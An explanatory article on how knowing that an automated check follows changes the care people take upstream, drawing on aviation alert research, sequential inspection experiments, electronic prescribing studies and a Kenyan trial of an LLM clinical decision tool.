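# How an automated check downstream changes the care people take upstream

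## Why a second check can weaken the first

In many kinds of work, software now checks what a person has already checked. A clerk in an accounts office compares an invoice with its purchase order and approves it for payment. Overnight, a program holds back any approved payments that look like duplicates or list a changed bank account. Knowing about the program may make no difference to the clerk on a slow morning, but on the last day of the month, with two hundred invoices waiting, she may well spend less time on each one than she would if hers were the last check before payment.

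The clerk's reading of the invoice is the upstream check, the one made first. The program is a downstream filter, an automated check that acts after the clerk has decided. Relaxation is a drop in the first checker's effort or accuracy caused by knowing that another check follows. Each check has a miss rate, the share of real problems it lets through, and the two together have a joint miss rate, the share that gets past both. A company adds the filter to lower the joint miss rate. How far the rate falls depends on both the program's quality and how much the clerk relaxes.

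A clerk may reasonably take less care if the program is cheap and reliable, since the clerk's time may be worth more elsewhere. The problem starts when someone estimates the office's accuracy by combining the program's accuracy with the accuracy the clerk had before the program was introduced.

### Who checks first

People and automated checks can share a task in three arrangements, and readers can easily mistake a study of one for evidence about another. In the accounts office, the clerk decides first and the filter acts afterward. When she decides, she knows that the filter will check the invoice but not what the result will be.

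Suppose instead that the program screens the invoices first and gives the clerk a list of suspicious ones. Seeing the results before she starts makes a different failing possible, automation bias, which means using a machine's output, or lack of output, in place of one's own search for information. She may reject a flagged invoice without reading it, or skip an unflagged one. If the program marks fields on the screen while she reads, she may rely on the marks already there and also take less care because she expects more marks to appear.

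Relaxation in the strict sense occurs only when the person acts before the filter, because only then does knowing that a check is coming influence the person on its own, with no machine output to rely on. Research in which the person acts after the machine or alongside it is indirect evidence. It is still useful because people in all three arrangements set their effort partly by what they believe about the machine, and because much of the research on people and automated checks uses those two arrangements.

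### Four routes to relaxation

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. The usual explanation is that nobody can tell whose effort produced the result, so individuals lose little by slacking. Psychologists have tested social loafing in laboratories with groups of people, and it isn't clear that it also occurs when a person works with a program. Because software can't be blamed, a clerk might still feel solely responsible for an invoice that a program will check.

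Risk compensation can occur even when no colleague is involved. People adjust their behaviour to the danger they perceive, as when a driver with better brakes follows the next car more closely. They only have to believe that a mistake will now do less harm, and that belief can be false. A clerk whose employer has announced a filter has the same reason to relax whether or not the filter works.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system, or the work it covers, less often because the system is usually right. It builds up with experience. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA memorandum, quotes a letter from an airline's flight training manager about good first officers who returned to the older Boeing 707 to train for command. After as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, they showed "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled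 their en-route training time. This is one manager's impression, and the pilots had been supervising automation, so the machine acted first and the person checked it. Wiener and Curry also conjectured that moderately reliable equipment could be the most dangerous. Operators of very unreliable equipment stay practised at handling failures, and very reliable equipment seldom needs them to intervene, but moderately reliable equipment looks dependable for long enough that they are unready when it fails.

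The remaining reason is that people deliberately save scarce time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI-written drafts while other work waits in line. The reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that escapes causes a loss K. Review reduces the remaining risk at a proportional rate κ, so the first minutes catch the most. Each unit of review time also adds a penalty θ for delaying everything else in the queue. A reviewer who minimises the expected total loss passes a draft without further review whenever π is below θ/(κK), and otherwise spends (1/κ)·ln(κKπ/θ) on it.

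The cost θ depends on how congested the team is. In one worked example, Bartolucci and Vivo change only the mix of drafts, making risky ones more common. The extra review and rework lengthen the queue, θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the chance of error needed for reviewers to read a draft at all rises from about 11% to about 33%. Reviewers then approve drafts without reading them even when the chance of an error is nearly one in three, just when errors are most frequent.

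Bartolucci and Vivo offer their model as an account of under-verification that needs no cognitive bias, and nobody in it is lazy or deceived. The model is theoretical, with no field data, and in it the machine works before the person, but it extends easily to the accounts office. A filter that will catch most of what the reviewer lets through lowers K, the expected cost of an escape, and a lower K raises the reading threshold just as a longer queue does. If the filter misses 20% and the queue stays the same, K falls to a fifth and the threshold rises fivefold.

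The routes should produce different patterns, which helps in interpreting the evidence. Loafing should shrink once a manager can trace each miss to the person who made it. Risk compensation should begin on the day the employer announces the filter, whereas complacency should be weak in the first week and grow with each month that the filter performs well. Time-saving should rise and fall with the workload. Few real settings will separate the routes cleanly, and which one is at work makes little difference to the joint miss rate.

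### Backup alerts that became the main cue

Wiener and Curry distinguished automating the control of an aircraft, which leaves the pilot monitoring the computer, from automating the monitoring, which has the computer monitor the pilot. Cockpit alerts are the second kind of automation, so the person acts first and the automated check follows, as in the accounts office. Their memorandum lists as research questions when operators come to rely on alerts "as primary devices rather than as backup devices", and whether this is sound practice, but they had no data on it. None of their fifteen design guidelines, which cover topics such as false alarms, training and the format of warnings, addresses a backup that has become the main source of information.

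This behaviour later became known as "primary/secondary task inversion", a term that *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) credits to articles Wiener published in 1985 and 1987. Its example is the altitude alerter. When a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude, the pilots should watch the altimeter and call out when a thousand feet remain. One of them also sets the new altitude in the alerter. It lights up, and in some aircraft sounds, as the aircraft approaches that altitude, and it warns again if the aircraft strays from it by more than a few hundred feet. The alerter is meant to back up the pilots' own reading of the altimeter, but in an inversion they wait for the alert instead.

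One crew in the study was descending to 15,000 feet while both pilots programmed a holding pattern into the flight computer. The captain disconnected the autopilot to stop an unexpected turn, which also cancelled the automatic level-off. At about 14,600 feet, a horn sounded because the aircraft was too low. The captain mistook it for the routine reminder that comes before the target altitude and called out "Out of 16 for 15". He had inferred the altitude from the horn instead of reading the altimeter. The first officer looked up, saw 14,500 feet and corrected him. The pilots' own check had failed, and the alert led to a correction only after the aircraft had descended too far. It spent about twenty seconds below its cleared altitude.

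Pilots had complained that the approach chime sounded so often that they no longer heard it, and critics argued that crews were relying on it and had stopped watching their altitude. Regulators made the chime optional. Several pilots in the sample of Palmer and colleagues then blamed its absence for their errors. One, approaching Kennedy airport in New York, had descended to 2,200 feet when cleared to 3,000, and wrote that his aircraft had only a dim light and that a chime would have saved him. If the chime had made pilots less vigilant, removing it evidently did not restore their vigilance in every cockpit. But the same pilot had never known the autopilot in that type of aircraft to miss an altitude, so his trust in the autopilot may explain the lapse better than the missing chime.

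These hundred reports are voluntary, and pilots who file them gain limited immunity from penalties. Half come from older cockpits and half from computerised ones. Palmer and colleagues accept that such reports can show what kinds of incident occur but not how often. They coded a missing cross-check in 8 of the 50 reports from older cockpits and 13 of the 50 from newer ones, a difference that is suggestive at most. They also remark that redundant checking is a sort of "luxury" task that tired or busy crews drop first, which points to scarce time as much as to complacency.

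Another report shows how easily an onlooker can mistake a different error for dependence on a device. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reprints a first officer's account of a climb out of Atlanta. The controller had cleared the aircraft to 4,000 feet, but it was passing 5,000 when he asked for its altitude. The captain had recently moved from aircraft with an altitude alerter to one without, and the first officer thought he had "subconsciously become dependent on that device". A second report on the same flight, evidently the captain's, gives a simpler explanation, which is that he believed the clearance was to 10,000 feet. If he had set an alerter to that altitude, it would not have sounded at 4,000.

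The aviation record contains one good description of a backup becoming the main cue, a few pilots' reports consistent with it, and no measurement of how large the effect is.

### Multiplying miss rates

Wiener described the protections around a flight as "imperfect, cascaded filters", each of which may stop an error or let it pass. He first presented the idea at the public hearing on Northwest Flight 255, which crashed at Detroit in 1987 after the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. The crew didn't notice the mistake, and the warning device that should have alerted them never sounded.

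The simplest way to estimate the joint miss rate of a person and a filter in series is to multiply the person's miss rate, h, by the filter's, a. Suppose a clerk misses 10% of bad invoices and a mediocre program misses 20%. Out of a thousand bad invoices, the clerk passes 100 and the program passes 20 of those, so the joint miss rate is 2%, four-fifths lower than the clerk's alone.

The calculation is valid only if the two checks fail independently, meaning that the program is no more or less likely to miss an invoice because the clerk missed it. If both tend to miss the same invoices, the joint miss rate is higher than the product, and calculating how much higher requires a further formula. Relaxation is a separate problem because it changes the clerk's miss rate, h, and it can do so even when the two checks fail independently. The product is still correct if h is the clerk's miss rate with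 the program in place, but it is wrong if h is the 10% measured the year before.

Wiener warned that a new protection must not reduce safety elsewhere. His examples were emergency beacons whose batteries leaked acid onto the airframe, checklists grown too long to complete properly, and a collision-avoidance display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. He did not include crews who look less carefully because the protection exists.

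### A reviewer who chooses how hard to look

How bad could it get? A small model gives one answer. It is an illustration, with round numbers and no data behind it. A reviewer chooses an amount of effort e so as to minimise

c·e + L·a·exp(−k·e)

Here c is the cost of a unit of effort, L is the loss from a miss (scaled by how often a problem is present), and k is the rate at which effort finds problems. The term exp(−k·e) is the reviewer's miss rate, h, which is 1 at no effort and falls by the same proportion with each added unit of effort. The filter's miss rate, a, is 1 when there is no filter. It multiplies the loss because a problem does harm only if both checks miss it.

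The reviewer stops adding effort when one more unit costs as much as the loss it averts, that is, when c = k·L·a·exp(−k·e). The reviewer's miss rate is then h = c/(k·L·a), so cutting the filter's miss rate, a, to a fifth multiplies the reviewer's by five. The joint miss rate is a·h = c/(k·L), which doesn't depend on a. As long as the reviewer makes any effort at all, the quality of the filter therefore doesn't affect how many problems get through.

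Bartolucci and Vivo's rule already has the same algebra, with θ in place of c. For every draft the reviewer reads at all, the risk left after review is θ/(κK), however risky the draft was before.

With c/(k·L) set at 10%, the model gives these figures:

| Filter's miss rate | Reviewer's effort, relative to no filter | Reviewer's miss rate | Joint miss rate | Joint rate if the reviewer had not relaxed |
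|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |

A filter that misses 20% raises the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 50% and leaves the joint rate at 10%, five times the 2% the company expected from multiplying 20% by 10%. When the filter misses only 10%, the reviewer stops looking. A better filter than that does lower the joint rate, to 5% when it misses 5%, but the reviewer is no longer checking anything. The reviewer is better off in every case. In the 20% row, the sum of the reviewer's effort and expected loss drops by about half, entirely because of saved effort.

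This argument depends on four assumptions. The reviewer knows the filter's miss rate and adjusts to it exactly. Nothing, such as habit, pride in the work or a written procedure, stops the reviewer's effort from falling to zero. The filter catches the same share of problems whether the reviewer was careful or hurried. And the reviewer suffers only from problems that get past both checks.

Changing any one of these can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the reviewer still misses 10% without a filter, but half of the loss they face comes from a penalty for each personal miss, whether or not the filter catches it. Adding a filter that misses 20% then raises the reviewer's miss rate only to about 17%, and the joint rate falls to 3.3%. The exact cancellation also depends on the exponential curve. If the reviewer's miss rate follows 1/(1 + k·e) instead, the joint rate falls with the square root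 of the filter's miss rate, from 10% to about 4.5%. Misplaced trust can raise the joint rate. A reviewer who believes that the filter misses 20%, when it really misses 40%, will let half the problems through, and the joint rate will be 20%, twice what it would be with no filter.

Full offset, in which people relax enough to cancel the whole benefit of the check, is an extreme case, and evidence from aviation gives a reason to doubt that it is usual. The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is too close to terrain or sinking too fast near it, became mandatory on American airliners in 1974. Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in terrain accidents by 1980, despite false alarms that pilots disliked. According to Wiener, such accidents had virtually disappeared in the United States by 1993 and had fallen sharply in the other countries that required the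 device. Other measures may have contributed, including a ban on idle conversation in the cockpit at low altitude. Even so, if pilots relaxed because they had the alarm, they did not relax nearly enough to cancel such a large gain.

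## Two human inspectors in sequence

Pilots' reports cannot separate the effect of expecting a second check from the effect of years of trust in a particular device. Laboratory experiments can separate them by using a person as the second checker. The first checker then knows only that someone else will look at the same items, and has no machine to trust or distrust. These experiments isolate the effect of a person's place in the sequence, so they serve as a baseline for the studies of software.

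### First inspectors whose findings stay private

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for the letter E. Some of the grainy images also contained an F, which stood for harmless tissue that looks like a tumour. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that people moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how long they searched and how much of the image they uncovered. A coloured frame put mild pressure on anyone who took more than about nine seconds per image. Targets were rare, though far more common than cancers in real screening. Of the 320 images, 32 contained one or two targets, with nine targets in each block of 80 images.

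In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 worked as the first of two inspectors and 21 as the second. Cymek told the first and second inspectors that neither would see the other's findings and that only their combined result would count. This is a blinded sequence, meaning the second checker does not see what the first decided. The inspectors had no real partners, but a joint login, a flashing connection icon and, for second inspectors, an eight-minute wait made the partnership believable. Cymek later combined the records of first and second inspectors into team scores.

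Cymek found no social loafing in either position, despite expecting it in both. People working alone uncovered 88.6% of the image area, first inspectors 89.5% and second inspectors 87.5%. Of the nine targets in a block, people working alone found 3.58 on average, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10. Chance could explain these differences in targets found.

The teams found 6.38 targets per block, or 71%. Two independent inspectors, each as good as the people who worked alone, would have found 65%. The teams beat that figure because the people in pairs happened to do better individually than the people who worked alone, not because partners caught what the other tended to miss. Multiplying the pairs' own miss rates, 50% for first inspectors and 54% for second, gives a joint miss rate of 27%, close to the 29% that teams actually missed. Multiplication therefore predicted the result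 well, provided that the rates came from people who knew they were in a pair. Teams also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over the session compared with 1.6 for individuals.

Cymek chose groups of about twenty to detect large effects, and groups that small can reveal only large ones. The detection results are still fairly reassuring. A rough 95% interval calculated from the reported statistics runs from no difference to first inspectors finding about 1.8 more targets per block than people working alone, so a serious loss is unlikely. The search times are less conclusive. Team members averaged about 7.7 seconds per image and people working alone about 8.0, but the experiment was much too small to show whether that 4% gap was real. Small effects can matter in practice. If a clerk's miss rate rises from 10% to 13%, the program that checks invoices after the clerk receives 30% more bad ones.

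An earlier study from materials testing used people with backgrounds closer to real inspection work. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) had 29 trainees and researchers find and size signs of defects in ultrasonic images of a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. Each person did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it afterwards. Neither detection nor sizing differed significantly between the two conditions. But people missed only about one of the 37 defect signs in either condition, so detection had almost no room to improve, and lapses would have had to be fairly common to show up. Sizing was harder, with about five errors when people worked alone and six when they expected a partner to follow. Participants may also have noticed that they were doing the same task twice and repeated their routine.

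In both tasks, participants had only one job. In a simulated chemical plant, Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had participants check product quality while doing two other jobs, which should have made saving time more tempting. Cymek reports that neither the first nor the second checker took less care when the sequence was blinded.

### Passing the findings on

Cymek's second mammogram experiment removed the blinding. First inspectors knew that their marks would go to a partner. Second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first, but Cymek had scripted them to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired. Every target was marked in the first three blocks, and none was marked in the fourth. Each group had 19 people.

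| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 7.6 s | 8.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Image area uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| Targets found in the last block, of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors. However, relaxation would show up as a difference from people working alone, and second inspectors did not differ significantly from them in time, area or targets found. Part of the gap in search time arose because first inspectors spent about 17% longer per image than people working alone, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They may have treated the job as a quick confirmation of someone else's marks and hesitated to add their own.

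The combined score for the last block was 6.06 targets, nearly twice what individuals found, so a second search was still useful after the marks failed. But this score doesn't come from pairs who really worked together. It combines the results of first inspectors whose marks nobody saw with those of second inspectors who had just lost a seemingly perfect partner. Real first inspectors found less than half the targets, and Cymek suggests that a partner of such moderate quality might have made second inspectors work harder.

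Second checkers relaxed much more in the chemical plant task than in the mammogram task. When they could see the ratings of a highly reliable first checker, they verified far fewer products than people working alone and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. The first checkers, whose partners saw their ratings, kept up their effort. Even with the relaxed second checker, teams caught more defects than individuals. Cymek suspects that the heavier workload explains the difference between the two tasks, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

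What the second checker learns firsthand about the first seems to matter more than how the first is described. Bertović gave 55 people an inspection report containing 13 errors and told some of them that its author had long experience. The report identified about 92% of the defect signs but gave wrong measurements for many of them. Being told about the author's experience had no detectable effect. Participants rated their own work above the author's, and they found a larger share of the defect signs than the report had. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether the checkers were less careful than they would have been on their own.

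The main evidence that checking in sequence can harm performance comes from Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*. Their participants looked for 12 planted errors in a transcript-checking task, either alone or with a peer, a faculty member or a computer that checked before or after them. Bertović reports that people in a sequence made more errors than people working alone, especially when they thought the other check was reliable, and did better when their own work was identifiable. In Cymek's account of the same study, the loss occurred among people who checked second. They spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

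Blinding therefore protects effort mainly in the second position, because the second inspector can't quickly confirm a result they haven't seen. Its benefit for accuracy looks smaller. Two studies compared accuracy, though neither result shows how hard people tried. In a Dutch breast screening study that Cymek reviews, blinded double reading found slightly more cancers than unblinded double reading, but also produced slightly more false alarms. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

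### A robot in the first position

The same laboratory tradition includes one experiment with a machine first in the sequence and a person second. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared people who inspected images of circuit boards alone with people who received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The arm only moved a camera over some of the boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks. Each of four blocks contained 80 images and 24 defects. The marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but five defects in the fourth had no mark.

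The 42 people in the analysis were all students. Those working after the robot searched as long as those working alone and uncovered about as much of each board, but they found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects instead of 4.2, missing 34% rather than 15%. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept up the physical routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, measurements of search time and area can look normal even when the check has become weaker, which is a reason to give more weight to the detection figures in the mammogram experiments than to the effort figures.

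The estimate is weak because it rests on only five defects per person. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.058. The drop may also have been more a response to three flawless blocks than to having a partner, which would make it automation complacency or automation bias rather than social loafing.

Two checks still caught far more defects than one. People working alone missed about 20% of all defects over the session. If people in the robot condition left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together missed 1.8%, about a tenth as many, because the robot overlooked only 5 of 96 defects and people caught most of those. Had they been as attentive as people working alone, the rate would have been 0.8%, so their reduced attention roughly doubled it.

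### Two people watching the same machine

A drop in care is easier to find when two people do the same job at the same time. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people supervise an automated chemical process while doing two other tasks. On 144 occasions, they could open the raw data to check the machine's diagnosis. People working alone did so 112 times on average, compared with 85 times for people who believed that a partner beside them was monitoring the same process. The gap widened during the 48-minute session.

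At least one member of each team verified the diagnosis on 125 occasions, not significantly more than the 112 for individuals. This does not rule out a benefit from the second person. If two people had each checked as often as the individuals did, and independently of each other, at least one of them would have checked on about 137 occasions, so the observed gain was roughly half of what independent checking would have produced. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the figures measure how often people checked, not how many faults they missed.

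In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitoring with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and teams did no better than individuals. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they each monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams outperformed individuals. In Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), expecting individual tracking and feedback also reduced this loafing but did not eliminate it.

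### Why the first check may hold up

The first of two inspectors does not become less careful by default. The mammogram, canister and chemical-plant experiments all tested for this effect, and none found it. One plausible reason is accountability. A first inspector who passes on marks leaves a record that the partner can judge, whereas someone who monitors alongside another person can skip a check unnoticed. The feedback experiments support this explanation, as do the extra seconds first inspectors spent when they knew their marks would be visible.

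It can't be the whole explanation, though. First inspectors in the blinded mammogram task kept up their effort when no partner could see their marks, and Bertović promised participants anonymity. These people still had a complete task of their own, with images to search and findings to record. They also had instructions to do it well and knew they were in an experiment. Someone who weighed effort only against the harm of a joint miss could behave very differently. If each unit of effort cut that person's miss rate by the same proportion, and they missed 60% alone, as Cymek's solo inspectors did, they would have no reason to search at all when paired with a partner who missed 54%. The real first inspectors uncovered nearly nine-tenths of each image. They did not know their partner's miss rate, but something other than that calculation was evidently sustaining their effort.

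A program may raise or lower the first checker's sense of responsibility. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank loan processing. They rated the human's responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was another person. If that feeling carried over into work, a first checker might relax less when a program checks next than when a colleague does. But the effect is small, and the study did not measure how carefully anyone checked.

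Laboratory experiments probably underestimate the problem, because participants know a researcher is recording them and so have a reason to try. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot experiment and asks for tests with skilled workers in their real jobs. Many participants in the mammogram experiments were students too, working for about an hour on a task they would never do again.

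The first inspectors in these experiments also never learned how good the second check was, because nobody returned missed targets to them or told them what a partner had caught. A clerk, by contrast, may hear about the invoices that a payment filter stops. An hour with an unknown partner can show whether people loaf as soon as they hear that someone will check after them, but it is too short for them to become complacent about that later check.

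## Doctors prescribing with automatic safety alerts

In electronic prescribing, as in the accounts office, the check comes after a person has done the work. A doctor enters a prescription, and the software then checks it for dangers such as an excessive dose or a harmful interaction with another drug. If it finds one, an alert prompts the doctor to cancel the prescription or give a reason for keeping it. Unlike Cymek's inspectors, the doctor learns the result within seconds.

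### Dangerous orders, with and without alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The students had to prescribe every medicine except those they thought unsafe, and they could open a standard drug reference at any time.

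Each student worked through three scenarios in each of three conditions. In the control condition the alerts were off, and the researchers told students this and advised them to use the drug reference. In the correct condition an alert appeared whenever a student entered the dangerous order. In the faulty condition the system gave no alert for the dangerous order but gave a false one for a safe medicine.

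Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous orders without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the danger, they missed 77.8%. The rise from 49.1% to 77.8% appeared in both short and long scenarios, and also when the researchers interrupted students with another task.

Students evidently assumed that an order was safe if no alert appeared. The researchers had told them that "alerts are highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check with the reference. The assumption made some sense for anyone who believed what they were told about accuracy. In the short scenarios, one order in three was dangerous. If the system caught 90% of dangerous orders and never raised a false alarm, an order that it passed without an alert would have less than a 5% chance of being dangerous. But the alerts in the experiment failed in half of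 the scenarios that had them, and in the short scenarios, one in four of the orders passed without an alert was dangerous.

Students may have relaxed before entering an order because they relied on alerts to catch errors, or they may have doubted an order but let it stand when no alert appeared, which is automation bias. The experiment can't separate the two, and both make a person working with an automated check miss more errors.

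### If alerts fail one time in ten

Lyell and colleagues did not measure the overall miss rate, but their figures can be used to calculate an example. Suppose alerts fail on 10% of dangerous orders. If the checks were independent, students would miss 49.1% of those orders, their unaided miss rate, and 4.9% of all dangerous orders would get through. With the miss rates observed when alerts were switched on, about 15.3% would get through, three times as many. Of that, 7.8 points come from silent alert failures (10% of 77.8%) and 7.5 from correct alerts that students override (90% of 8.3%).

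Lost vigilance explains less of the gap than overrides do. If students had stayed as careful as they were without alerts, silent failures would have contributed 4.9 points instead of 7.8, so the loss of care adds 2.9 points, while overrides add 7.5. Simple multiplication underestimates the joint miss rate mainly because it assumes that an alert always stops the order, when a prescriber can dismiss it. Some students dismissed alerts because the medicine treated a symptom the patient had, or because it was the "patient usual dose". If the system blocked flagged orders outright, only the silent failures would remain, and the joint miss rate would be 7.8%, about 1.6 times the prediction.

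On these figures, alerts are still well worth having, since 15.3% is less than a third of 49.1%. They would have to miss about 59% of dangers before students did as badly as with no alerts.

Both calculations assume that people rely on alerts equally whatever the failure rate, which is unlikely. Prescribers would probably trust the system less if they noticed more than half of all dangers slipping through. Conversely, Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate automation led to more over-reliance, so students whose alerts failed only 10% of the time might have missed more than 77.8% of the silent failures. Even if they had missed every one, the joint miss rate would have been 17.5%.

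### What the students stopped checking

The simulated system also logged when students opened the drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed those logs, leaving out the scenarios with interruptions.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
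| Missed the danger after looking it up | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the danger without looking it up | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Share of task time spent in the reference | 34.0% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

Students could not tell whether the alerts were correct or faulty until one appeared or failed to appear. The 44.2% who looked up the dangerous drug with correct alerts therefore include some who followed a link in the alert to the reference. The 15.4% rate with faulty alerts, a third of the rate without alerts, better reflects how often students checked unprompted when they knew alerts were on.

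Fewer look-ups explain only part of the loss. Among students who never opened the entry for the dangerous drug, the miss rate rose from 57.5% to 82.8%. Some of that rise comes from students who would have looked the drug up with the alerts off. But even if all of them missed the danger, the rate would have reached only about 73%, so students probably also recognised fewer dangers from memory. In the faulty condition, nearly half of the students who did open the entry still prescribed the drug. Human factors researchers call this looking but not seeing, and Cymek's robot experiment produced a similar pattern.

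Overload seems an unlikely cause. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that students who missed dangerous orders had experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught them. Students found longer scenarios more demanding and spent a smaller share of their time in the reference (19.5%, down from 33.6%), but faulty alerts did not cause more errors. The students who missed dangerous orders may have had a lower load because they skipped checking, which left them less to think about. The students had no time limit, so we can infer little from the experiment about doctors with a queue of patients, for whom saving time would matter most.

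### How far to trust the 77.8%

The biggest difficulty is that every failure to warn about a dangerous drug came with a false alarm about a safe one. Students withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of the faulty scenarios, compared with 7.4% in the control condition. In the scenarios without interruptions, about half of those who saw the false alarm opened the reference entry for the drug it named, three times the share who opened the entry for the dangerous drug. Students may also have noticed after a few scenarios that each list contained one problem. If so, a false alarm would have led them to think they had found it and could stop searching. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on the two kinds of error.

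Students also spent a much smaller share of their time in the reference in the correct condition, which had no false alarms (18.2% compared with 34%). But a correct alert gives students information they would otherwise look up, so this difference isn't clear evidence that they took less care. A system that failed silently, with no false alarms, would provide a much better test.

The control condition may also have exaggerated the difference. Telling students that the alerts were off and advising them to use the reference may have made them more careful than people who had never used alerts. The students were also beginners, and only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing. They missed half of the dangers without help, which gave them good reason to rely on the software. No patient could be harmed. Experienced doctors might rely on alerts less because they know the drugs, or more because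 years of use have made them trust the system. The experiment doesn't show which is true.

Interviews suggest that at least some prescribers recognise the problem. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a large English hospital. Participants described expecting the system's safety measures to catch errors and felt that this made them complacent. They also described dismissing warnings without reading them because there were so many. These correspond to the two leaks in the worked example, silent failures and overridden alerts, though a study of 23 volunteers can't show how common either is.

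In *When Silence Signals Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) raise the same concern about AI systems that screen orders for pharmacists and suppress alerts they classify as low-risk. They argue that when most orders pass without interruption, people come to treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, even as the model's accuracy drifts. Their editorial offers no new data. In the systems they describe, the AI often acts before the pharmacist, so automation bias is the more likely problem.

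### Clinicians with an AI check on every visit

The best field evidence on AI order checking points the other way. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that sends the patient record to a large language model each time a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red forces the clinician to read a warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. The model also ran, unseen, for clinicians without the tool, so both groups were measured the same way.

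That hidden mode makes the study unusually useful because it records what clinicians entered before the model responded. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red for at least one section fell from about 45% at the start to 35% at the end of the study, eleven weeks later. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from the alerts and avoided the mistakes that triggered them. If they had become less careful, their share of red responses would have risen. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for clinicians without the tool.

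Penda gave its clinicians strong reasons to make an effort. Managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues, and coaches followed up every week. This resembles the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the monitoring experiments. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

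Another limit of the red rate is that it counts only problems the model can detect. The rate would still fall if clinicians learned to avoid whatever turns the screen red but took less care over everything else. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of records found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the model's final rating of the treatment was green. That is a lot of missed errors, even allowing for how often two physicians reviewing the same visit disagreed about whether it contained an error. But the figure combines clinicians with and without the tool. Comparing the two groups' error rates on green visits would come closer to testing whether the tool makes clinicians less careful.

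Overall, clinicians who had the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, according to the physicians' ratings. If they became less careful about the dangers the model misses, the tool still prevented more errors than this added. The benefit to patients is less certain. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of the same tool with 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients in the analysis. Reviewers were more likely to judge treatment plans appropriate when clinicians had the tool, but treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups.

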